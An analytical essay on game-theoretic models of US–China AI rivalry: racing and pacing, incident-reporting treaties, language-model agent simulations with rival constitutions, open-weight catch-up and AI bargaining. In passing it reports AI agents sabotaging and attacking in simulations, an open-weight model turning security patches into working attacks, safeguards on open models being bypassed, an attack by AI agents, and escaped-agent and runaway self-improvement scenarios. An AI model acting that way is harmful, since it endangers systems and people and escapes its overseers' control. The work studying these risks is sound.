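These doubts don't produce a veil of uncertainty if both governments expect to come out ahead. Trump wants to preserve the American lead, and Beijing is betting it can do without American chips. Their public confidence may be partly a bargaining tactic, so it is weak evidence of what they believe. Still, neither government has behaved as if the risk of soon being the weaker side would lead it to accept a neutral rule on training limits.

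The parties know less about who will have the next serious accident or whose networks an escaped AI agent will attack. Suppose a state loses 1 unit by reporting an accident and the other state gains 3. Both then gain from a reporting rule if each expects to have between 25% and 75% of the accidents. The rule can hold even when accidents are split fairly unevenly, because a report helps the recipient more than it hurts the sender. In the voting example, a loss hurts more than a win helps, so agreement is much more fragile.

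The two governments could therefore agree more easily on procedures for reporting, testing and investigating accidents than on a body with the power to set training limits. Their September agreement on an incident channel fits this prediction, but it requires so little of them that they might have accepted it for other reasons.

The leading AI companies have more reason to doubt their future positions, because a competitor's next model can change their ranking. While none of them knows which company a rule will slow most, they might accept common audits or a waiting period. A small developer can be much surer that it will not lead and that compliance will take a larger share of its revenue, so it has less reason to accept rules that the leaders design. Companies in one country also have a government that can turn an agreement into law and enforce it after their positions have changed. The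 United States and China have no such authority above them, so each has to keep its rival willing to stay in the agreement.

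## What do simulations with rival factions of AI agents show?

Real coalitions rarely rewrite their basic rules, so researchers can't observe the same rivals under dozens of different constitutions. In 2026 a few researchers ran this kind of experiment with language-model agents, AI systems that are given a description of their situation and reply with a move. Each agent is also given a constitution, here a short list of plain-language rules ranked by priority.

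A search program improves the rules. It runs a game under one constitution, scores the result, and passes the score and a log of the moves to a language model, which writes a revised constitution. The program keeps the versions that score well and revises them again. The model that plays the agents stays the same throughout.

The constitutions in these simulations mostly tell agents how to act, unlike those in Buchanan and Tullock's theory. Only one of the studies below lets the agents vote on their own rules.

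### One constitution for everyone

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a grid of 36 squares. Two teams of three gather wood, stone and gems for two building projects, and agents can also attack or steal. Every ten turns an overseer removes the agent that has delivered the least, so an agent can save itself by harming a teammate. At most two agents survive all 40 turns.

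The score is

*S* = 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*,

where *P* is the share of the building work completed, *V* the share of agents that survive and *C* the frequency of aggression. Negative results count as zero. Since *V* cannot exceed one third, *S* cannot exceed 0.6.

| Constitution | Work completed | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, hoard and protect yourself | 26% | 100% | 0.000 |
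| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Five rules written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Seven rules found by the search | 91% | 0% | 0.556 |

Under the first of the seven rules, an agent carrying something its team needs must deposit it at once. Agents told only to be helpful, harmless and honest spent 62% of their actions on messages and other social moves. Under the seven rules, that share fell to 0.9%, because each agent could predict what its teammates would do.

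The search had an advantage in this comparison because it received up to 30 rounds of feedback from the same game, while Claude wrote its rules in one attempt, from a prompt that explained the game but did not give the scoring formula. The search was also unreliable, with the best scores from five attempts ranging from 0.255 to 0.577. The result supports precise rules over general principles when everyone follows the same rules, but it does not show whether rivals would accept them.

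### Two factions that rewrite their rules in turn

In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave each of two factions its own constitution. Three "Blue" cooperators and three "Red" free-riders each started with 100 units of money and played 20 rounds. In each round, an agent could put any share of its money into a common pool, pay to punish another agent, send a message or rest. The pool grew by half and was split equally among all six agents. Contributing 1 unit therefore returns 0.25 to each agent, which leaves the contributor 0.75 worse off and the group as a whole 0.5 better off.

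Blue's first rules required its members to contribute at least 60% of their money and to punish persistent free-riders, while Red's required its members to contribute at most 15% and to promise more than they gave. In each of 30 generations, the program revised Blue's rules against Red's latest rules, then revised Red's against Blue's new rules.

| Generation | Blue's score | Red's score |
|---|---|---|
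| 1 | 0.370 | 0.177 |
| 5 | 0.609 | 0.398 |
| 10 | 0.782 | 0.441 |
| 15 | 0.792 | 0.541 |
| 20 | 0.792 | 0.797 |
| 30 | 0.777 | 0.782 |

The scoring formula explains much of this seemingly hopeful result for rivals. In this game *P* measures how fully the agents use the pool, *V* is always 1 because nobody dies, and *C* measures free-riding within the faction. The highest possible score is 0.8, so both factions finished close to the maximum. The formula does not include an agent's private wealth. Red began with rules for free-riding, but the search rewarded it for giving them up, whereas a government that expects to gain from racing has no such reward for stopping.

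The factions also made no agreements with each other, and each had rules only for its own members. The experiment therefore shows how two rivals adapt to each other but does not test whether they could agree on common rules first.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the game with the pool multiplied by 1.2, 2 and 3 instead of 1.5. Contributing still costs the individual money in every version, and the final scores again lay between 0.767 and 0.800. The result therefore holds for more than one multiplier, although each version had only one search run, and the run at 1.2 had reached only generation 26.

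Changing Red's goal made far more difference. In another run, the search rewarded Red only for lowering Blue's score, and Red started with rules that forbade its members from contributing. Blue's score averaged about 0.20. Faulty code spoiled nine of the 30 generations, but Blue stayed below 0.29 in all the others. Red's score reached 0.823, which is higher than the published formula allows, so the formula cannot fully describe how the researchers calculated the scores. The large gap between 0.78 and 0.20 is therefore more reliable than the exact scores.

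### When a faction gains from the other's loss

The same researchers also had the factions compete on a larger grid, where each had its own building projects and agents could not see who belonged to which side. At first, the search rewarded Red only for its own score. Red started with rules for sabotage but ended up working mostly on its own projects, and the two factions' scores were almost unrelated. The researchers then changed the target to a faction's lead, meaning its own score minus its rival's. In this game, scores can fall below zero, and attacking the rival does not lower the attacker's own score. The next table shows the results.

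| What the search rewarded | Blue | Red | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red's own score, with Blue's rules fixed (all generations) | 0.65 to 0.73 | 0.48 to 0.60 | 1.09 to 1.31 |
| Each faction's lead (generation 30) | 0.191 | 0.383 | 0.574 |
| Each faction's lead, both see all moves (generation 30) | −0.102 | 0.165 | 0.063 |
| Each faction's lead, only Red sees all moves (generation 30) | −0.138 | 0.277 | 0.139 |

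The factions' combined score was lower when both competed for a lead. Scores varied widely between generations, so the order of the last three rows means little, but the combined score was below 1 in every generation the paper lists for those runs. Part of the drop may come from letting Blue's rules change, since they were fixed in the first run. Even so, the pattern fits the race models, in which a party takes the largest risks when it considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

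Red did better when only Red could see all the moves. When both factions could see them, Blue led for most of the run and Red overtook it only near the end. When Blue saw only its own three agents, Red led in 25 of 30 generations, by as much as 0.503. A third version, in which neither side could see the other, failed because of faulty code, so the experiment does not show the effect of mutual secrecy, which is more common between great powers.

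In a further test, Blue kept the seven rules from the first study while Red searched for ways to beat them. Red trailed Blue in all 30 generations, by an average of 0.27. Its average deficit grew to 0.66 when the researchers made attacks by a lone agent much less likely to succeed and joint attacks more likely to. This slightly supports measures that make cheating physically difficult, because the larger deficit did not require changing a constitution.

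Kumar and colleagues also wrote a 20-line program that walks up to the nearest opponent and attacks, and it killed every Blue agent by turn 8. The search never found anything as effective, so the search is a poor stand-in for a determined opponent, and its results don't show that the seven rules are robust.

### Rules from outside and rules by vote

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared constitutions found by a search program with constitutions written by the agents themselves. They ran 180 games with six agents each. Some groups had no constitution, some had to follow the rules from the search, and some voted on their own rules. In the voting groups, each agent could propose up to two amendments every ten turns, and amendments passed by simple majority without debate.

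The table gives each entry's average score over ten games, calculated with nearly the same formula as in the first study. In the public goods game, each player receives 10 tokens a round.

| Game | No rules | Rules by vote | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with building projects | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading between pairs | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, pool multiplied by 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
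| Public goods, pool multiplied by 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, pool multiplied by 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The imposed rules did best where the agents faced a clear collective action problem. In trading, where each agent had its own goods and goals, the differences were too small to matter. A second set of games with a multiplier of 1.5 gave almost the same averages as the first.

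The order reversed when the multiplier was too low for cooperation to benefit the players. The search had found its rules for a multiplier of 1.5, at which six players who each contribute all 10 of their tokens get back 15 each. At 0.75 they get back only 7.5 each, so they would do better to keep their tokens. The imposed rules still called for full contributions. Agents in the voting groups knew the new multiplier and adopted rules that suited it better.

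The score does not reflect how much income players lose under the imposed rules. It is the players' wealth divided by what they would earn if everyone contributed fully, and that amount shrinks with the multiplier. Full contribution therefore gets about the same score in all three versions, even though the players' income falls by half between the first and the last.

### Who would carry out the punishment?

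One rule from the search was to spend a token punishing any player who had contributed less than the maximum, which took 3 tokens from that player. None of the 30 voting groups in the main comparison proposed anything like it. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that a self-governing group is reluctant to punish its own members.

That goes further than the evidence. Only ten of the 30 groups played the game that let members punish others at their own expense. And 29 of the 30 did adopt penalties, such as a 5% deduction for contributing too little, but they relied on an authority to enforce them, and the simulation had none. Treaties can have the same weakness when they provide for sanctions that no member wants to pay for.

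Punishment doesn't seem to explain the higher scores either. Spending on punishment counts as conflict in the paper's appendix, and conflict was zero in every public goods game, so no agent spent anything on punishing another. The agents apparently contributed because their rules required it.

Self-interested players would contribute only if the threat of punishment made free-riding unprofitable. At a multiplier of 1.5, a player who keeps all 10 tokens while the other five contribute gets 22.5 instead of 15. Each punisher takes away 3, so three of the five would have to punish to make free-riding unprofitable. If three players form a faction and all keep their tokens, each of them gets 17.5, while the three contributors get 7.5 each. The rule allows each contributor one punishment token a round. If all three punish and spread the penalties evenly, each free-rider is left with 14.5, slightly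 less than the 15 they would get by contributing. If only two punish, the free-riders keep 15.5 on average, so free-riding still pays more. The threat can therefore deter a faction as well as a lone defector, but only if every contributor spends its punishment token, and each would save a token by letting the others punish.

### Simulated governments and companies

The agents described so far played invented games. In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) built agents representing real institutions, such as chipmakers and ministries, and compared their output with public records. The agents work from dated evidence such as votes, company filings and lobbying reports. The collection covers 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents on AI.

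One task is to predict whether a policy helps or harms each party it affects. Performance is measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A single model that looked at the whole case scored 0.77, compared with 0.65 for separate agents that each judged only their own position. Letting the agents see each other's answers once did not help (0.64), but three rounds of messages raised the score to 0.70. In a smaller test on 20 bills, agents that talked for up to 20 rounds never did better than they had alone.

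Le and colleagues report that one round of exchange did improve predictions when the agents held different evidence, with each seeing only the clause that affected it. This makes sense, since agents who have all read the same document have little to tell each other. But these agents had nothing at stake, whereas the states in Fearon's models gain by exaggerating what only they know.

The agents could also propose joint action to a partner of their choice. They made 74 proposals on 15 policies. Fourteen of these formed seven pairs, in which each agent had independently made a proposal to the other. China received the most proposals, with seven, followed by the European AI Office with six and Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI with five each. Le and colleagues say these parties were popular because they hold what others need.

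One of the simulated pairings can be compared with real events. The agents for Nvidia and Microsoft chose each other as partners in an American pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power. Both companies did join, committing $30 million and $20 million respectively, but they were two of six firms that made separate promises to the programme, and there is no record of a deal between them. The simulation identified who would contribute but missed the government's role in bringing them together. This is a serious omission for agreements on AI, because much depends on who convenes the parties.

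In the most relevant case, 13 agents responded to the American chip export controls of 2022. The agents formed 77 coalitions, none with both an American and a Chinese member, and planned two rival supply chains. When the researchers required each agent to include a rival in its proposals, 37 of 72 coalitions had both American and Chinese members. The agents then agreed on verified sales of less powerful chips, a joint research fund for older chip technology, and market access in return for an end to retaliation. These agreements did not cover the most advanced chips.

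Le and colleagues accept that the difference comes from the instruction, so neither figure estimates how likely a real agreement is. Washington and Beijing did agree on an incident channel in 2026 without being required to, though this committed them to much less than a deal on chips would. The agents also changed position less readily than most diplomats do. Over ten rounds of argument about the controls, agents using one language model changed position once in 370 opportunities, and those using another did so 13 times in 390.

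A harder test is whether the agents act like the institutions they represent. In predicting which of 15 kinds of public action each party took in response to a policy, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.25, compared with 0.12 for always answering "comply". Even the successes may partly reflect memorization, because language models are trained on news reports. In a test of several models on six recent outcomes, one whose training data supposedly ended before those events still got four right.

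### How far do the results apply to states and firms?

The two-faction results rest on very few games. Each came from a single search run, and the program normally scored a constitution on two games. The number of games affected the result in one test on the grid, where the search rewarded Red only for harming Blue. With two games per constitution, Red's success fell from 0.87 in the fifth generation to 0.51 in the last, but with five games it ended at 0.83. The comparison of voted and imposed rules is more reliable because it has ten games for each entry, although all ten used the same imposed constitution.

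The six agents are also less independent than they seem, because in all three studies of constitutions the same language model played every agent and rewrote the rules. Blue and Red therefore had the same habits and read instructions the same way, which makes each easier for the other to predict. Two governments have different histories and advisers, and may read the same clause differently. Le and colleagues also cite research in which people simulated by language models agreed with each other too readily, and a review that found 15 of 35 simulation studies had no support beyond looking plausible.

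The simulations differ most from agreements between states in that the agents are told to follow the constitution, and they mostly do. As in the repeated games earlier, a self-interested player would keep a rule of full contribution only if it gave the next round enough weight. Here the weight must be at least 0.6, because a player who cheats gains 7.5 tokens once and then loses 5 in every later round if cooperation ends. The simulations don't test this condition, which determines whether an agreement between states can last.

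Someone outside the game also chose the rules and imposed them on everyone. No international body can do that to the United States or China, so the findings on imposed rules apply better to domestic regulation, where a government can impose rules on its own companies. These findings suggest that a regulator should write specific instructions and revise them when the incentives change.

Even a regulator would have to decide what to maximise before starting a search, and rival governments disagree about what that should be. Kumar and colleagues gave productivity a weight of 0.5, survival 0.3 and conflict 0.2. The rules found by the search still beat the general principles under 27 other sets of weights. But every set treats the agents as interchangeable, so the score is the same whichever two of the six survive. A government deciding whether to sign an agreement cares a great deal about which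 side the survivors are on.

Unlike language-model agents, the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold experiments stood to lose their own money. But agents cost less to run and can repeat a game many times, so they are useful for finding flaws in a proposed rule before people test it. No one has yet run the experiment most relevant to rival coalitions, in which two factions of unequal strength would vote on a common constitution and each could reject it or leave later.

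## Under what conditions do these models stop predicting well?

Most of the models so far assume that the parties agree on how dangerous AI is, expect to deal with each other again, include everyone who can build dangerous systems, and predict each other's behaviour correctly. If one assumption is wrong, several models fail at once. Earlier sections described three narrower problems: treaties work worse when nobody knows where the danger begins, bargains break down when power shifts quickly, and a divided government may not deliver what it promised.

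### When the parties see different games

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries judge the risks and rewards of racing in the same way, which they list as a limit of their model. In the earlier example, a country that accelerated against a slower rival gained 2 but lost *c* because of the added risk. Suppose A puts *c* at 1 and B puts it at 3. A then believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, while B believes it is in a stag hunt. The table shows the payoffs each expects, with A's first.

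| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 6, 6 | 3, 5 |
| **A races** | 7, 1 | 5, 3 |

A single party that is unconcerned about the risks is enough to remove the equilibrium of a stag hunt in which both sides pace development. Suppose A is unconcerned and races whatever B does. B would pace if A did, but B can see that A will not, so both race. Reassuring B doesn't help, because its doubts about A are correct.

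The disagreement also makes a trade possible. B gains 3 if both pace instead of racing, while A gives up only 1 by pacing when B does. B could pay A between 1 and 3 to hold back, provided that A loses the payment if it races. But A then profits from seeming unconcerned, so B can't simply trust what A says about how worried it is.

Two governments, A and B, can end up racing even when both are worried about the danger, because one is unsure whether the other is worried. With a cost of 3, B paces only if it is at least two-thirds sure that A will, so it races if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that A sees little danger.

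Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* how harmful a state must think losing control of superintelligence would be before it holds back. In their main case, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which harms everyone. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. The next table applies their formulas to two equal rivals, and to a leader that would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. Each figure is the lowest level of harm from losing control at which a state holds back.

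| State | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| A clear leader | Any cost | 1.4 |
| The leader's follower | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two equal rivals that put the cost at 3 could hold back together, but neither would do so alone. If there is a clear leader and both put the cost at 2, the leader holds back while the follower races to overtake it. A model that assumes equal rivals does not predict this outcome. Once the leader puts the cost above 1.4, the result depends on what the follower believes, so a leader that wants a joint pause gains most by convincing its rival of the danger.

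The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its exact thresholds also depend on invented payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* warns that only the order of the payoffs in its own tables deserves much weight, and the same applies here.

Whether players see a dilemma can depend on how likely they think a disaster is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. If both always choose safe development, each can expect 59 points. If both always choose unsafe development, each can expect 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding a disaster, which is worse than 59 only if the risk of disaster is above about 13%. A player who puts the risk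 at 10% expects about 61 points when both choose unsafe development and so sees no dilemma, while one who puts it at 20% expects about 54.

Experts fall on both sides of that line. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which, depending on the question, 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) cites a February Pew survey in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Roussel and colleagues infer from such polls, open letters and new safety institutes that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't measure how large a loss the leaders in Washington or Beijing expect, which is what matters in these games.

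### When the contest may end soon

Threats of retaliation work only if there is enough future left to lose. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, let *T* be the payoff from racing alone, *R* the payoff if both pace and *P* the payoff if both race. The threat to race for ever after a breach deters cheating when the weight on the next round, *d*, satisfies

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the payoffs from the first section (5, 3 and 1), *d* must be at least 0.5. If racing alone brings a decisive lead worth 9, *d* must be at least 0.75. The weight *d* reflects both impatience and the chance that another round will take place. Several other arrangements in earlier sections also depend on it.

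| Arrangement, with the numbers used earlier | Lowest weight on the next round |
|---|---|
| Two states pace under the threat of retaliation | 0.50 |
| Players contribute fully in the simulated public goods game | 0.60 |
| Two unequal rivals keep Grossman's constitution | 0.78 |
| Three states accept majority voting | 0.80 |

Faster AI progress requires faster monitoring and diplomacy, even if nothing else changes. Suppose two governments meet every six months and, ignoring impatience, there is an 85% chance each time that the contest will still be open at the next meeting. All four arrangements can work. If AI progress doubles in speed, six months bring as much progress as a year did before, and the chance falls to 72% (0.85 × 0.85). Majority voting and the constitution then fail, although simple retaliation can still work. If the governments checked on each other and responded every three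 months, the chance would return to 85%.

A known end date is worse for cooperation than an uncertain one. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning, repeated back to the first round, leads them to race from the start.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a case where AGI may arrive in any round and both countries switch to racing after a breach. A country that accelerates benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives before the other responds. If profits in the meantime are the same at either speed, pacing holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is no greater than the cost *c* divided by the gain from accelerating alone. With a gain of 2, that limit is one half when the cost is 1 and one in ten when the cost is 0.2. Retaliation makes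 restraint possible without the extra profit that countries needed in the version where each committed to one pace.

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI for research, and ruled out extra computing power as the explanation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites the lack of visible bottlenecks and suggests that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) could be less than a year away.

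That forecast extrapolates far beyond a short trend. Readers also have to take the estimate partly on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Salvaggio (2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*) adds that Anthropic commissioned the report, which appeared about two weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason to be cautious about the cause of the speed-up, although METR saw internal test scores that outsiders have not.

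OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports rapid progress, from a lower base. In October, the company's agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models, and OpenAI says people remain central to its research. These are the company's own measurements. Together with METR's review, they support planning for a shorter horizon, but they do not show that one system will soon decide the competition.

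A faster pace also makes secrecy more valuable. According to Rodriguez, METR saw test scores for three internal models that were better than any available to the public. If development doubles in speed, the same deployment delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model hides twice as much progress. Verification may also become less reliable near the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows a race during development but adds instability at the final "breakout" stage. Several years of compliance would therefore be weak evidence that an agreement would survive that stage.

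Elections can also shorten a government's horizon. Roussel and colleagues note that the four-year presidential cycle in the United States gives the ruling party reasons to favour short-term decisions. Suppose a president's party has an even chance of losing office within two years and cares only about what happens while it governs. The weight it places on the next half-year then falls to 0.84, or to 0.71 after including the 85% chance that the contest stays open. Real governments usually care about what follows them, so the effect should be smaller. But a rival also has to consider that a successor may leave the agreement, as the United States has twice done with the Paris climate agreement.

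### When outsiders can catch up

In an earlier example, a treaty between two leading states was stable because no other state could build frontier systems. Open-weight models weaken that assumption because anyone can download, run and further develop them. By current estimates, the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

| What the test measures | Lag behind closed models | Source and date |
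|---|---|---|
| General capability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months | UK AI Security Institute, mid-2026 |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

The trend is less clear than the size of the gap. The British institute, AISI, found that the cyber gap had narrowed from an earlier 6 to 10 months. But the general gap grew slightly, from about three months in October 2025, as listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, to the four months Epoch AI measured in May. A few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American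 models.

Open-weight models can already do harm. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that users can easily bypass an open model's safeguards because nobody controls access to it. Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

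How much open models from outside an agreement weaken it depends on how their developers keep up with the frontier. Suppose the signatories slow to half speed. A developer four months behind that continues at full speed using its own methods would catch up in eight months, and one seven months behind would catch up in 14. But if outsiders advance mainly by copying frontier models, they would slow down too. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, calls the way open models keep closing the gap a "rubber-band dynamic" and thinks its future depends on whether leading firms can stop others from replicating their models at lower cost.

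The danger from outsiders also makes restraint less valuable to members. In the two-state treaty, each member's restraint gave both states a benefit of 6, and the member lost 8 by restraining itself. If outsiders undo half the benefit, each member ends up with 3 + 3 − 8 = −2, and the treaty collapses. It survives only if outsiders undo no more than a third of the benefit.

Quick imitation weakens the incentive to race because it makes finishing second less bad. In Abraham and colleagues' example, the winner gets 10, the loser gets 2, and the cost of accelerating is 1, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the loser can soon copy enough to get 7, the gain from accelerating alone falls from 2 to 0.75, which is less than the cost, and the game becomes a stag hunt. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much more pessimistic result, in which greater shared danger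 widens the range of conditions where players deploy despite an expected loss. But it assumes that later developers gain little. A lag of only a few months is evidence against that assumption for commercial and many military uses, though perhaps not for a superintelligence that gives its owner lasting control.

Agreements can still govern who publishes the next model. China could bind Z.ai, for example, and the United States could bind its own developers. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models so far does not cover open ones. Even a binding rule could not recall copies people have already downloaded.

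### When the parties misjudge each other's demands

Most of the predictions so far assume that the parties reach an equilibrium, but parties that are unsure of each other's plans may not reach one. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* drops this assumption for negotiations between advanced AI systems, including systems that might represent rival national projects.

In the model, each of two AI agents can commit in advance to limits on how it will bargain, such as never accepting less than half. A commitment can also depend on what the other agent has committed to. Each agent decides when to commit and whether to learn about the other's commitments first. They then exchange demands and, if the demands are compatible, divide the resource. If the demands are incompatible, as when one agent has committed to demanding 50% and the other 70%, both fall back on their outside options,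 which may include conflict.

Commitments can clash. For example, two parties divide 10 units, and each commits either to a firm demand for 7 or to a flexible position. If both demand 7, their demands exceed the 10 units available.

| | B is flexible | B demands 7 |
|---|---|---|
| **A is flexible** | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **A demands 7** | 7, 3 | 1, 1 |

This is a game of chicken. Suppose each party thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will be flexible. Each then expects 4.6 from a hard demand and 4.2 from flexibility, so both demand 7 and both end up with 1. An equilibrium analysis would rule out these beliefs because they are wrong, but the parties learn this only after they have committed.

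Either party could avoid the clash by waiting to see what the other demands, but it may not want to. If A knows that B will look first, A can demand 7 and leave B to accept 3. B expects 4.6 from committing without looking, so it prefers the risk. DiGiovanni adds that an agent might also close its information channels because a rival has less reason to make a threat that the agent can't see.

Fearon attributes bargaining failure mainly to hidden information and promises that nobody can trust. The model excludes both causes, yet conflict can still occur. Better technology for making binding promises could therefore make agreements easier to keep but harder to reach.

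*Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) notes that programs able to read each other's source code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, which people who meet only once often cannot do. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in bargaining strategies that leaves every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two governments could agree to keep an incident channel open even if their talks on training limits failed. But making failure less harmful also makes hard demands more tempting, so the agreement should apply only if neither side has raised its demands because of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, warns that AIs or the people directing them might lock in commitments that rule out these arrangements.

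Nobody has tested the model on real negotiations. It covers only two agents and leaves out their reputations and their developers' choices. Governments today also bargain more loosely than the model's agents do. In September, for example, Washington and Beijing accepted a text that left their dispute over global governance open. The model would become more relevant if governments delegated more of their bargaining to AI.

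Even AI systems that only give advice could change how a government behaves. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had frontier language models play a race game in which players choose between safe and unsafe development, and found that the models' strategies were more extreme than those of human players. If rival governments relied on similar models, both might be unusually cautious or unusually reckless. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests models on classic games in realistic settings, including one in which a defence minister negotiates limits on autonomous weapons with a rival. Such tests can reveal a model's tendencies before officials rely on it, but they are a weaker guide to what a government would do, because diplomats can reject a model's advice.

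### Conditions and failures

The table brings the conditions together with the direction in which each prediction changes.

| Model | Condition it needs | Evidence in late 2026 | Prediction if the condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt between two states | Both see a large enough danger | Experts disagree widely, and leaders' own estimates are unknown | The less worried state races and the other follows |
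| Race between equal rivals | Neither has a clear lead | The long-term balance between the United States and China is uncertain | A worried leader may hold back while its follower races |
| Cooperation under threat of retaliation | Another round is likely, and breaches come to light quickly | Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but nobody knows when the contest will end | Racing, unless monitoring and responses become faster |
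| Majority voting or a constitution between rivals | Even more weight on the future | The same evidence | These fail before simple retaliation does |
| Pacing by two firms | Each soon sees the other's progress | Anthropic has tested at least three internal models better than any public one | Secret racing becomes more attractive |
| Treaty between the two leading states | Outsiders cannot recreate much of the danger | Open models trail by about four to seven months | The treaty gains less time, and members may give it up |
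| Race for a winner-take-all prize | Later developers gain little | Imitation is quick so far, but nobody has tested this for superintelligence | Racing is less attractive than the model predicts |
| Bargaining in equilibrium | The parties' expectations of each other are correct | Governments still leave room for compromise, and AI negotiators are untested | Talks fail more often, even without secrets or broken promises |
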